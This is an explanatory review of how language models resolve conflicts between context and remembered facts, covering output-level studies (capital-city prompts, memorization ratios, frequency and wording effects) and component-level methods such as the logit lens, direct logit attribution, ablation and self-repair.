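# How language models choose between memory and context: evidence from individual components

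## What a knowledge conflict is and which parts of a model handle it

A language model that receives the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" has two sources for its answer. The prompt gives London, the context answer. The other source is the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training text repeatedly pairs Poland with Warsaw, so the weights favour Warsaw, the remembered answer. Researchers call this kind of disagreement a knowledge conflict, and they call what the weights hold parametric knowledge, or memory.

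The prompt comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), which paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts of the same form. Capitals work well because a country normally has only one, so each prompt sets one remembered answer against one answer from the context. The tested models gave one of those two cities at least 80% of the time. Nothing in the prompt indicates which source to trust, so either city is a reasonable reply.

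The false sentence creates a conflict only in a model that would otherwise have answered Warsaw. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, therefore kept only the questions that a model answered correctly before they added any false context. This precaution matters most for small models and obscure facts. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models and added other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. Without false context, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (two older open families that recur in this research) named the right author 0% of the time, so they had no remembered answer to override when they repeated a false author from the prompt.

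### Three kinds of conflict

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts conflicts by where the disagreeing information is located. The Poland prompt is a context-memory conflict, the kind researchers have studied most.

An inter-context conflict arises between two passages in the same prompt. It is common in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, because one document may be out of date or false. The model's memory usually plays a part too. Jin and colleagues built a version in which one sentence gives the true capital and another gives a false one, and the knowledge stored in the weights agrees with the true sentence. Passages can also conflict without contradicting each other outright. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes six types of conflict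 (misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity), and some of the conflicts among its 5,781 samples can be detected only after several steps of reasoning.

The third kind, intra-memory conflict, lies within the weights. Xu and colleagues describe it as a model giving different answers to questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently. They trace it to contradictory training text, to the random choice of words during generation, and to editing methods that change a stored fact in some phrasings but not others. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) use a narrower definition in *Where Knowledge Collides*, in which two biographies in the training text conflict if they describe the same person and agree on everything except one attribute. They trained models on invented people such as Niels Cavalli, whose two biographies might name different universities,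 and then had the models complete a sentence about where he studied. This definition is better suited to a search inside the network because the experimenter knows which two facts to look for, whereas answers that vary only because the program picks words at random may not reflect any stored contradiction. Pham and colleagues could name only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict, so most of the evidence about heads and neurons concerns conflicts between context and memory.

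### Which source is right

Either the prompt or the model's memory can be the right source to follow. Argentina's men won the football World Cup in 2022, so a model trained before the 2026 final has them stored as the reigning champions. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, the prompt correctly reports that Spain beat Argentina in that final, and the memory is out of date. The remembered answer is the one to keep when someone has planted false text in a web page or a message for a model to absorb. One form of this is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in material that the model will process.

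The two situations can look identical in the prompt, since in both a plain sentence contradicts something in the weights. A model that always followed the context would accept the planted sentence, and one that always relied on memory would still name Argentina as champions. Xu and colleagues observe that existing remedies contradict each other because their designers do not separate the two causes. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes that a model should identify the conflict, pinpoint the passage that causes it, and give both answers. The context in the Poland prompt is always false, but the experimenters use it to find out how a model chooses, so they do not count the answer "London" as a failure.

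### The parts of a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. Each vector then passes through the layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

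Each layer has two kinds of component that compute updates and add them to the vector at every token position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and later layers take their input from what earlier layers have added.

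Attention heads move information between positions. A head at position i assigns a weight to that position and to each one before it, and the weights sum to 1. It then transforms the vectors at those positions with a learned matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the output as the sum over j ≤ i of a_ij · x_j · W_OV, where a_ij is the weight on position j and W_OV is the head's matrix. The attention weights and W_OV depend on separate sets of learned parameters, so a head that places most of its weight on "London" might copy that word forward or add something that lowers its score.

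Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process each position separately. Each layer has thousands of neurons. A neuron compares the incoming vector with a learned pattern, turns the degree of match into a number, and multiplies a second learned vector by that number. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. Many researchers compare this to a lookup table, with the pattern as the key and the second vector as the stored value.

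After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In the Poland prompt, the final position is the end of "A:", and the answer depends largely on whether London or Warsaw has the higher logit there.

Attention helps deliver both the context answer and the remembered one. Only attention can bring London from the opening sentence to the end of the prompt. Recall from memory involves both feed-forward layers and attention. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, complete true statements when nothing contradicts them. Early feed-forward layers add many related attributes to the vector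 at the subject (here, "Poland"). Information about the relation ("capital of") then reaches the final position, and attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the subject. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, and the heads often held links between subjects and attributes in their own weights.

The components that store facts also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward layers play a key role in storing facts in GPT-type models, whereas facts are more concentrated in attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen design. A finding about GPT-2's components may therefore not apply to a newer model.

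### Why credit can be divided

Most of the component-level research rests on one equation. With x^l for the residual stream after layer l, a^l for the output of that layer's attention heads taken together, and m^l for the output of its feed-forward layer, the update at each position is

x^l = x^(l-1) + a^l + m^l

The same equation appears in Geva and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024). It holds even for GPT-J, which runs the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel instead of one after the other.

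Applying the equation layer by layer shows that the final vector is the original token vector plus every a^l and every m^l, where each a^l is the sum of its heads' outputs. Because the unembedding matrix acts linearly, multiplying this sum by it is the same as multiplying each term and then adding the results. The logits of London and Warsaw are therefore each a sum of contributions, one per component. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its components are 144 heads, 12 feed-forward layers and the original token vector.

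Suppose London's final logit is 14 and Warsaw's is 12. The gap of 2 in London's favour might come from one head that adds 3, another that subtracts 1.5, and the rest of the model, which adds 0.5. Researchers work with the gap because a single logit means little alone, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Before unembedding, the model rescales the final vector by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so analysts must hold that factor fixed to split the total among components. The sum also covers only what components add at the final position. When a feed-forward layer enriches the vector at "Poland", it adds nothing directly at the final position, and its effect is counted in the contribution of whichever head later carries the result forward.

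The sum describes one run of the model exactly, but it does not give the effect of changing a component. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that every later layer responds non-linearly to its input, so changing one term changes the terms after it. Ferrando and colleagues describe cases in which later components compensate for a disabled one (self-repair). If a head adds 3 points to London's score in the sum, removing it may therefore lower that score by less than 3. Measuring a component's contribution requires both the sum and an experiment that changes the component.

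### Outputs, layers and components

For some years, few researchers used this decomposition to study conflicts. In their survey, Xu and colleagues noted that most recent work had analysed models "at the output level", that is, by their answers. Some studies had also examined the model's confidence in its output, as measured by logits. Xu and colleagues found that researchers had given less attention to specific heads or neuron activations during a conflict, and they called for "more microscopic examinations" of how models decide.

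There was little research in the field at that point. Yu and colleagues had published the first study of individual attention heads in this kind of conflict in October 2023. Ortu and colleagues came across it that December while finishing a similar project, which they published in February 2024. Jin and colleagues published their study the same month, and Xu and colleagues single it out as a step forward. The first three groups all looked for heads that favour one answer or the other.

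An explanation of the model's choice can address the whole output, a layer or a single component. Studies of the whole output examine which answer the model gives, how often, and what in the prompt or the training data shifts the balance. They need no access to the network's interior, so they can easily cover many models and prompts. In studies of layers, researchers look for the depth at which the model starts to favor one answer. Fouilhé and colleagues did this with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network as if that were the final layer. In every model family they tested, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. In studies of components, researchers try to identify which heads or neurons made the model favor that answer, and whether the answer would change if they behaved differently.

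The coarser levels leave ambiguities. If a model answers Warsaw, some component may have raised Warsaw's score or lowered London's, and the answer is the same either way. Reading the stream layer by layer can separate those two cases, but it hides any cancellation within a layer. If one head adds 3 to London's score and another in the same layer subtracts 3, the total doesn't change. Whether heads raise Warsaw's score or lower London's matters to anyone who wants to change the model's choice, because strengthening a head that promotes Warsaw would do little in a model where Warsaw wins mainly because other heads lower London's score.

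## What the answers alone reveal

An output-level experiment needs no access to the inside of the network. The experimenter first asks a question without contradicting text to find out what the model remembers, then adds text that contradicts that answer and asks again. The experimenter counts how often the model gives the remembered answer, the answer in the added text, or something else.

### How the tests developed

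Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by replacing one name in a passage. They took a text saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. They summarised the answers in a memorization ratio,

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

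where p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. Replies that give neither drop out. In Google's T5 models, on questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

Swapping a name can leave a passage that makes little sense, such as one that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting each false answer. Models that had kept giving their remembered answers when names were swapped now mostly gave the false answers. When the new passage was the only evidence, the memorization ratio on one set of factual questions was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. When the prompt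 also contained a passage supporting the remembered answer, the ratios rose to 43.0% and 65.4%.

The two groups also checked the model's memory differently. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, so it could have read the answer there instead of remembering it. Xie and colleagues asked the questions without a passage. They kept wrong answers as well as right ones, since a wrong answer also comes from the model's weights, and discarded any question on which the model changed its answer after seeing the text it had written to support it.

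More recent designs often use a second language model to sort the replies. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters identifies the facts that the tested model can recall, then labels each reply under conflict as the remembered answer, the context answer or neither. Such a judge can handle paraphrases, but its own knowledge can affect its verdicts. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 50 replies with human ones. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person and 0.90 between two people. In one case, the tested model faithfully repeated a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous.

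### Larger models and remembered answers

The widest comparison so far is the replication by Fouilhé and colleagues. They tested 31 models: seven Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models, eleven Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion) and nine Ministral-3 models from Mistral (3 to 14 billion). They paired 218 countries with one another's capitals and dropped the few pairs in which the supposedly false city was also correct, leaving 47,299 prompts. They also added five other kinds of fact from an existing dataset.

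They scored the answers both by letting each model write up to ten tokens and searching them for either name, and by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two names. The rates from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.98 for remembered answers but only 0.73 for context answers, mainly because some models wrote a third answer, which comparing two names cannot record.

The table gives the results by kind of fact. The last column is the rank correlation between a model's size and how often it gives remembered answers. It would be +1 if every larger model gave them more often than every smaller one.

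| Kind of fact | Prompts | Mean rate of remembered answers | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |

All six correlations are positive, in line with what Yu and colleagues found in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The trend can be irregular within a single model family. Averaged over all countries, Pythia-2.8B gave the remembered capital about 64% of the time, Pythia-6.9B about 34% and Pythia-12B about 44%. For company headquarters, larger Pythia models tended to give fewer remembered answers than smaller ones.

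Part of the size effect probably arises because larger models know more and so more often have a remembered answer to give, which has little to do with conflict. When the prompt contained no false context, Pythia's share of correct answers across the six kinds of fact rose from 13% in the smallest model to 53% in the largest. The correlation with size is also weakest for capitals and official languages, the two kinds of fact that nearly all models except the smallest can recall.

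### The frequency effect

Yu and colleagues first reported that the choice depends on how often the names appear in the training text. They counted each country and city in the Pile, the 210 million documents used to train Pythia, and divided their prompts into ten groups by frequency. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its real capital. The models were also more likely to repeat an obscure false city, such as Palikir, than a famous one, such as Beijing.

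Mistral and Alibaba have not published their training text, so Fouilhé and colleagues used a general list of word frequencies in place of the Pile counts. They counted a model as supporting the country effect if the rank correlation between a country's frequency and the rate of remembered answers was at least 0.3 and the gap in that rate between the most and least frequent tenths of countries was at least 5 percentage points. Seventeen of the 31 models met both criteria. In Pythia-12B, the rate of remembered answers rose from 10.9% for the rarest countries to 74.5% for the most common.

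The effect was absent in the largest Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. These models may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well, because Qwen3 was trained on far more text than Pythia (36 trillion tokens, according to Alibaba, against 300 billion). Alternatively, the word list may not reflect Qwen3's training data well.

The result for Qwen3-14B may have a simpler explanation. The model gave the remembered capital no more than 2.4% of the time in any of the ten groups, which left almost no room for a difference to show. Qwen3-32B stayed between about 9% and 16%. Qwen3-Base-14B, the version of the 14-billion-parameter model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is the better counterexample. It gave the remembered capital between 21% and 32% of the time, with no upward trend.

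### Post-training, wording and filler

That later stage is called post-training, and its effect on the balance between memory and context differs between developers. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it lowered the rate of remembered answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, the rate rose by 20.9 points in the version trained to follow instructions and fell by 5.0 in the version trained to reason at length. The direction could also differ within a model family. On book authors, post-training lowered the rate by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 7.2 in Qwen3-14B. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same plain text, without the chat formatting that post-trained models normally receive, and the ten-token limit left the reasoning models no room to reason. These figures may therefore not match how the models behave in ordinary use.

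The wording of the question affected the answers more than model size or post-training did. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and tried five ways of asking: the "Q: ... A:" form, the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is", that unfinished sentence introduced by "Of course" or by "I learned that", and "Poland's capital is". Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0.0% of the time in the "Q: ... A:" form and 95.0% of the time after "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. For GPT-2 models, the rate changed by only 7 to 16 percentage points.

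The abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points, but the body gives it as 95. The 95-point figure is for Qwen3-14B and is the gap between its highest and lowest rates of *remembered* answers across the five wordings, with no other text in the prompt. The 80-point figure matches a separate test on Pythia alone, in which the rate of *context* answers changed by 80 points or more.

These results also affect how to interpret the missing frequency effect, because the frequency test used the "Q: ... A:" form. A model that almost never answers from memory in that form but almost always does in another has clearly stored the capitals. The missing effect is therefore weak evidence about whether the model stores the capitals of famous countries more firmly than those of obscure ones.

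Text unrelated to the question can also change how often a model gives the context answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues placed 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8B's rate of context answers rose from 29% to 93%. The same passage lowered the rate by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the base version of Ministral-3 3B. A fluent passage elaborating on the false claim, however, raised the rate in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

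Fouilhé and colleagues also changed "The capital of Poland is London" to "The capital of Poland is *not* London". Pythia-12B gave the context city a higher probability than the true capital on 51% of prompts without the negation and 9% with it. For Pythia-160M, the figures were 96% and 97%. The smallest model seems to repeat the city because its name appears in the prompt, regardless of the sentence's meaning.

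### Instructions and tasks

The models in that comparison received no instruction about which source to use. Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier studies seem to disagree because they mixed three situations. In the first, the model is given only a contradicting text, and the text's quality should matter most. In the second, the model's own answer is also present, and the outcome should depend on how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the instructions name the source to use.

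Jeripity Venkata tested this with 450 questions, each paired with one false sentence, and divided the questions into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In the condition that included the model's own answer, the model first answered the question, then read "New source disagrees", the false sentence and the question again. The tests of instructions used 100 questions. The table shows how often each model gave the context answer.

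| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the instructions said to use only the document, all five models gave the context answer every time. The instruction raised the rate of context answers by 29 to 94 percentage points, more than anything else in the study.

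After giving its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the false one on 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects but only 71.7% of questions about famous ones. When it saw the false sentence without first giving its own answer, the rates were 100% and 98.7%. As with Qwen3-14B, a frequency effect is hard to see when the model nearly always picks the same source, but changing the prompt can reveal one.

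The evidence for the framework is uneven. The words "New source disagrees" appear only in the condition where the model has already answered, so the lower rates there may come partly from that warning. When Jeripity Venkata instead quoted the model's earlier answer back to it in a single message, without the warning, GPT-5.5 still gave the context answer 98.2% of the time. The experiments did not test the claim that the quality of the text decides the first situation, since every false text was a single sentence of the same kind. Xie and colleagues provide support for that claim, having tried swapped names and fluent passages on the same questions.

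Sun and colleagues had already shown that the same contradiction can have opposite effects in different tasks. They counted something as a model's belief only if the model gave it consistently across several phrasings and rejected the alternative. For each belief, they prepared one passage that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it absurdly. If a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to debris from an asteroid impact, the plausible contradiction gives the pull of Mars's gravity as the cause, and the absurd one gives a dance party.

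The contradictions hardly affected how well the model copied a sentence from the passage, but they did affect tasks that required knowledge, whichever source the model was supposed to use. When asked to answer from memory alone, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When asked to answer from the passage alone, it did about 31 percentage points worse with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one.

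GPT-5.2's 33.7% looks very different from GPT-5.5's near-total resistance when told to use its own knowledge, but the tests differed in more than the model. Jeripity Venkata's instruction warned that the document might contain errors, and the false text was one sentence with a randomly chosen name. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from existing datasets of questions with more than one defensible answer.

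### Why the answers do not settle the mechanism

As *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the memorization ratio cannot tell a model that overrides a memory from one that has none. Suppose that a model can recall a share k of the answers in a test, that the context overrides a share o of those, and that the model repeats the context whenever it remembers nothing. Its rate of context answers is then

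(1 − k) + k · o

A model can score 80% on following the context because it knows only 20% of the answers and always sticks to those, or because it knows all of them but replaces four in five with the context's answer.

For the small models that could not name any book authors, k is 0, so the formula gives 100% whatever the value of o. Models of 1.4 billion parameters and above recalled at least 85% of the capitals, so for them the capitals test does measure a competition between memory and context.

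Keeping only the facts that a model can recall removes most of this ambiguity, but a model may still store a fact that it fails to recall. Fouilhé and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the true author and to a random false one, with neither name in the prompt. Every model favoured the true author at least half the time. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the weights favour the right name, but random guessing would also favour it half the time.

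The evidence that models store facts they cannot readily recall is stronger for much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original article up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. A conflict test that drops every fact a model fails to recall may therefore drop some that are in the weights and could still influence the answer.

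Two models that have learned the same facts and give the same answers may still follow different rules. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) demonstrated this with 75 small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each document gave an item a value, repeated that value several times, and later replaced it with a new value stated once. The right answer was always the newest value, which was also always the rarest, so a model could succeed by tracking either recency or rarity. All 75 models scored at least 99.9%.

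Liao and Liang then edited the documents so that the old value appeared once and the new value many times. The new value was still correct but no longer the rarest, so a model that relied on rarity should shift towards the old value. In three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the model did so on 9.8%, 47.7% and 97.7% of documents. These conflicts involve only information in the prompt, not stored facts, but they show that models with near-perfect scores can follow opposite rules.

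Suppose a model answers London when asked for the capital of an obscure country but gives the real capital of a famous one. Editing the prompt can show which rule the model follows only if the possible rules predict different answers to the edited prompt. Two different internal processes could also produce the same answer to every prompt.

Competition between heads could produce that pattern. On every prompt, some heads copy London from the context, others retrieve the real capital, and the model gives the answer with the higher score. If copying always gives London 14 points, while retrieval gives the capital of France 16 and the capital of Palau 11, the model answers Paris for France and London for Palau.

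The other way is a switch, in which an early component responds to how familiar the country is and the model then either retrieves the capital or copies London, never both. If the switch flips at the same level of familiarity where the outcome of the contest changes, the two models give identical answers and so have identical memorization ratios and frequency curves.

The scores the model gives to possible answers help a little in telling the contest from the switch. In the contest, the real capital of Palau should come a close second to London, while in the switch it should score low. But a low score could also mean that the model retrieved the capital and a later component lowered its score. A more direct test is to disable the heads that copy London and ask about Palau again. The real capital should now win in the contest, because the model has already retrieved it, but neither city should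 win in the switch, because the model never retrieved the capital.

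## How one component's contribution is measured

Researchers have to find the heads that copy London before they can disable them, and they use six main tools to do this. The logit lens and direct logit attribution read numbers from an ordinary run. Ablation, scaling, activation patching and path patching change something inside the network and measure how the answer shifts. Researchers usually report the results as a logit difference. For the Poland prompt, this is London's logit minus Warsaw's, so a positive number means the answer from the context has the higher logit.

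### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's last step to x^l, the residual stream after layer l:

logits_l = W_U · norm(x^l)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. For the Poland prompt, an analyst runs the model once, applies the formula to the vector at the end of "A:" after every layer, and records the logits of London and Warsaw. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if it had to produce one at that layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the formula amounts to setting the output of every later layer to zero.

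Fouilhé and colleagues took such readings in all 31 of their models, on 500 capitals prompts per condition. At each layer they computed

Δ_l = log P(context city) − log P(remembered city)

and averaged it over the prompts. This gap in log-probabilities equals the logit difference, because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. They used only the first token of each name, so the measure cannot separate San Salvador from San José if both begin with the token "San". They also took readings with 128 tokens of filler before the question and with the false sentence negated.

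The separation they found in the second half of the network could mean that the model has no preference until then. It could also mean that an earlier preference exists in a form the unembedding matrix cannot decode, since only the last layers have to produce output it can decode. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens often fails in this way. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the latest input token. The lens was also biased towards certain words. Averaged over a large sample of text, the word probabilities from most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

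Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer:

logits_l = W_U · norm(A_l · x^l + b_l)

Training adjusts the matrix A_l and the vector b_l so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This greatly reduced the bias and made the predictions at each layer more accurate.

Training the tuned lens to predict the model's final output creates a new problem. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports the objection that, on prompts requiring intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, the lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. In a knowledge conflict, it might therefore show London at a layer where the model has so far retrieved only Warsaw.

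Even a well-fitted lens reveals little in the first layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and three other models. After Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, and later layers changed about 80% of those predictions. To check the lens against the model's behaviour, they took the vector from a run on a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the vector was inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted at a late one. The switch occurred at about the layer the tuned lens had indicated.

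A newer alternative from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, replaces the remaining layers with a matrix J_l, which records how a small change at layer l alters the final vectors, averaged over many prompts and positions. The reading is W_U · norm(J_l · x^l), so it depends on what the vector tends to cause later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens works best between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 and is noisy before that. It may also suit small models poorly. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports that it performed worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

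An experiment that did not rely on a lens gives better support for Fouilhé and colleagues' finding. Jin and colleagues prevented the final position of GPT-2 XL from attending to chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the question's words mattered in the early and middle layers, while blocking the false city or the country in the opening sentence mattered in the middle to late layers. The information that distinguishes the two answers therefore seems to reach the final position late in that model.

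### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens reads everything that the components have added so far. Direct logit attribution reads the output of one component. If c is the vector that a component adds at the final position, its contribution to the logit difference is

(w_London − w_Warsaw) · c / σ

where w_London and w_Warsaw are the two cities' rows in the unembedding matrix, with the model's fixed scaling weights folded in. The number σ is the final rescaling factor, fixed at its value from the intact run. On the Poland prompt, the analyst records what each head and feed-forward layer adds at "A:" and applies the formula to each in turn. Ortu and colleagues used this kind of projection for whole attention blocks and for single heads.

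In a toy example with invented numbers, a small model has a head A, a head B in a later layer, and some feed-forward layers. Direct logit attribution gives +1.5 for A, −0.8 for B and +0.3 for the feed-forward layers. The logit difference is their sum, +1.0, and the model answers London.

Head A contributes more than London's entire lead, so removing it should leave a logit difference of −0.5 (−0.8 from B plus 0.3 from the feed-forward layers), and the model should answer Warsaw. But when the analyst removes A and reruns the model, the logit difference is +0.6 and the model still answers London.

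### Ablation: direct and total effect

Removing a component in this way is called ablation. The analyst replaces its output with zeros or some neutral value, lets the rest of the model run, and compares the new logit difference with the old one. The prediction of −0.5 was wrong because the outputs of B and the feed-forward layers changed when A's output was removed. The last row of the table shows one way they could have produced the +0.6.

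| Run | Head A | Head B | Feed-forward layers | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +1.5 | −0.8 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| A removed, the rest held fixed | 0 | −0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| A removed, the rest recomputed | 0 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 |

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the two kinds of removal in terms of causal inference. The direct effect of removing A is the change when every other component keeps its original output, here −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5. The total effect is the change when later components can respond, here 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The paper shows that direct logit attribution corresponds to the direct effect (with the sign reversed, since it measures what a component adds), while ablation measures the total effect.

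A component's direct and total effects can differ in either direction. A feed-forward layer that enriches the vector at "Poland" has no direct effect on the answer, but removing it may have a large total effect. Head A has a large direct effect and a small total one. Judged only by ablation, A might seem unimportant, although it supplied more than London's entire lead in the intact run. That large contribution might suggest that removing A would make the model answer Warsaw, but it would not.

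### Self-repair

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures the compensation by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. For head A, that gives −0.4 − (−1.5) = +1.1. *Copy Suppression* (2023) divides this amount among the later components. If a component contributed x before the ablation and y after it, its share is y − x divided by the sum of these changes across all the later components. B's contribution went from −0.8 to −0.1, so it accounts for 0.7 of the 1.1, or 64%. The feed-forward layers account for the other 36%.

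Once A stopped raising London's score relative to Warsaw's, B still lowered it, but by less than before, so B's share does not mean that B replaced A's contribution. The feed-forward layers did add more to London's lead than before. McGrath and colleagues saw both responses in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it recalled facts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

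McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads while models read ordinary text, and removing many of the later heads still triggered self-repair. The repair was rarely complete and varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the correct token's score ended up higher than before the ablation. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor guide to what will happen on a particular prompt.

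Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for the important parts of a model. Such a search only has to separate components that matter from those that don't. A few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial compensation, but those near the threshold may still be misclassified.

Self-repair is a bigger problem for the test that would distinguish a contest between heads from a switch. If the analyst disables the heads that usually copy London and other heads copy it instead, the model still answers London, and the result fits neither prediction. The analyst would have to check what the later heads did after the ablation before drawing conclusions about the original run.

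### The value that replaces the output

The replacement value also affects the result. Zeroing a head's output is the simplest choice, and Jin and colleagues used it to test layers and to switch off heads. But the later layers may never have received an input in which that head contributed nothing. Other researchers substitute the head's average output (mean ablation) or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation).

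Zeroing tends to shrink the final vector, and the model's rescaling step then enlarges everything that remains. With S for the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ for the factor after it, Rushing and Nanda give the change in one token's logit as

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect and nothing else responds. Suppose London's logit is 14, the head supplied 1.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.05. The logit then falls by about 0.9 instead of 1.5, although no other component has reacted.

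They measured this ratio for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 for all of those tokens after zeroing, 98.75% after mean ablation and 90.66% after resampling. Zeroing another head in the same layer could raise the correct token's score even when that head had been adding to it. In many layers, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure a rough guide.

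Measuring a logit difference avoids part of this problem. Rescaling multiplies the scores of London and Warsaw by the same factor, so it can enlarge the gap between them but not reverse its sign. In the toy example, a ratio of 1.05 would turn −0.5 into about −0.53, so the change to +0.6 must have come from other components.

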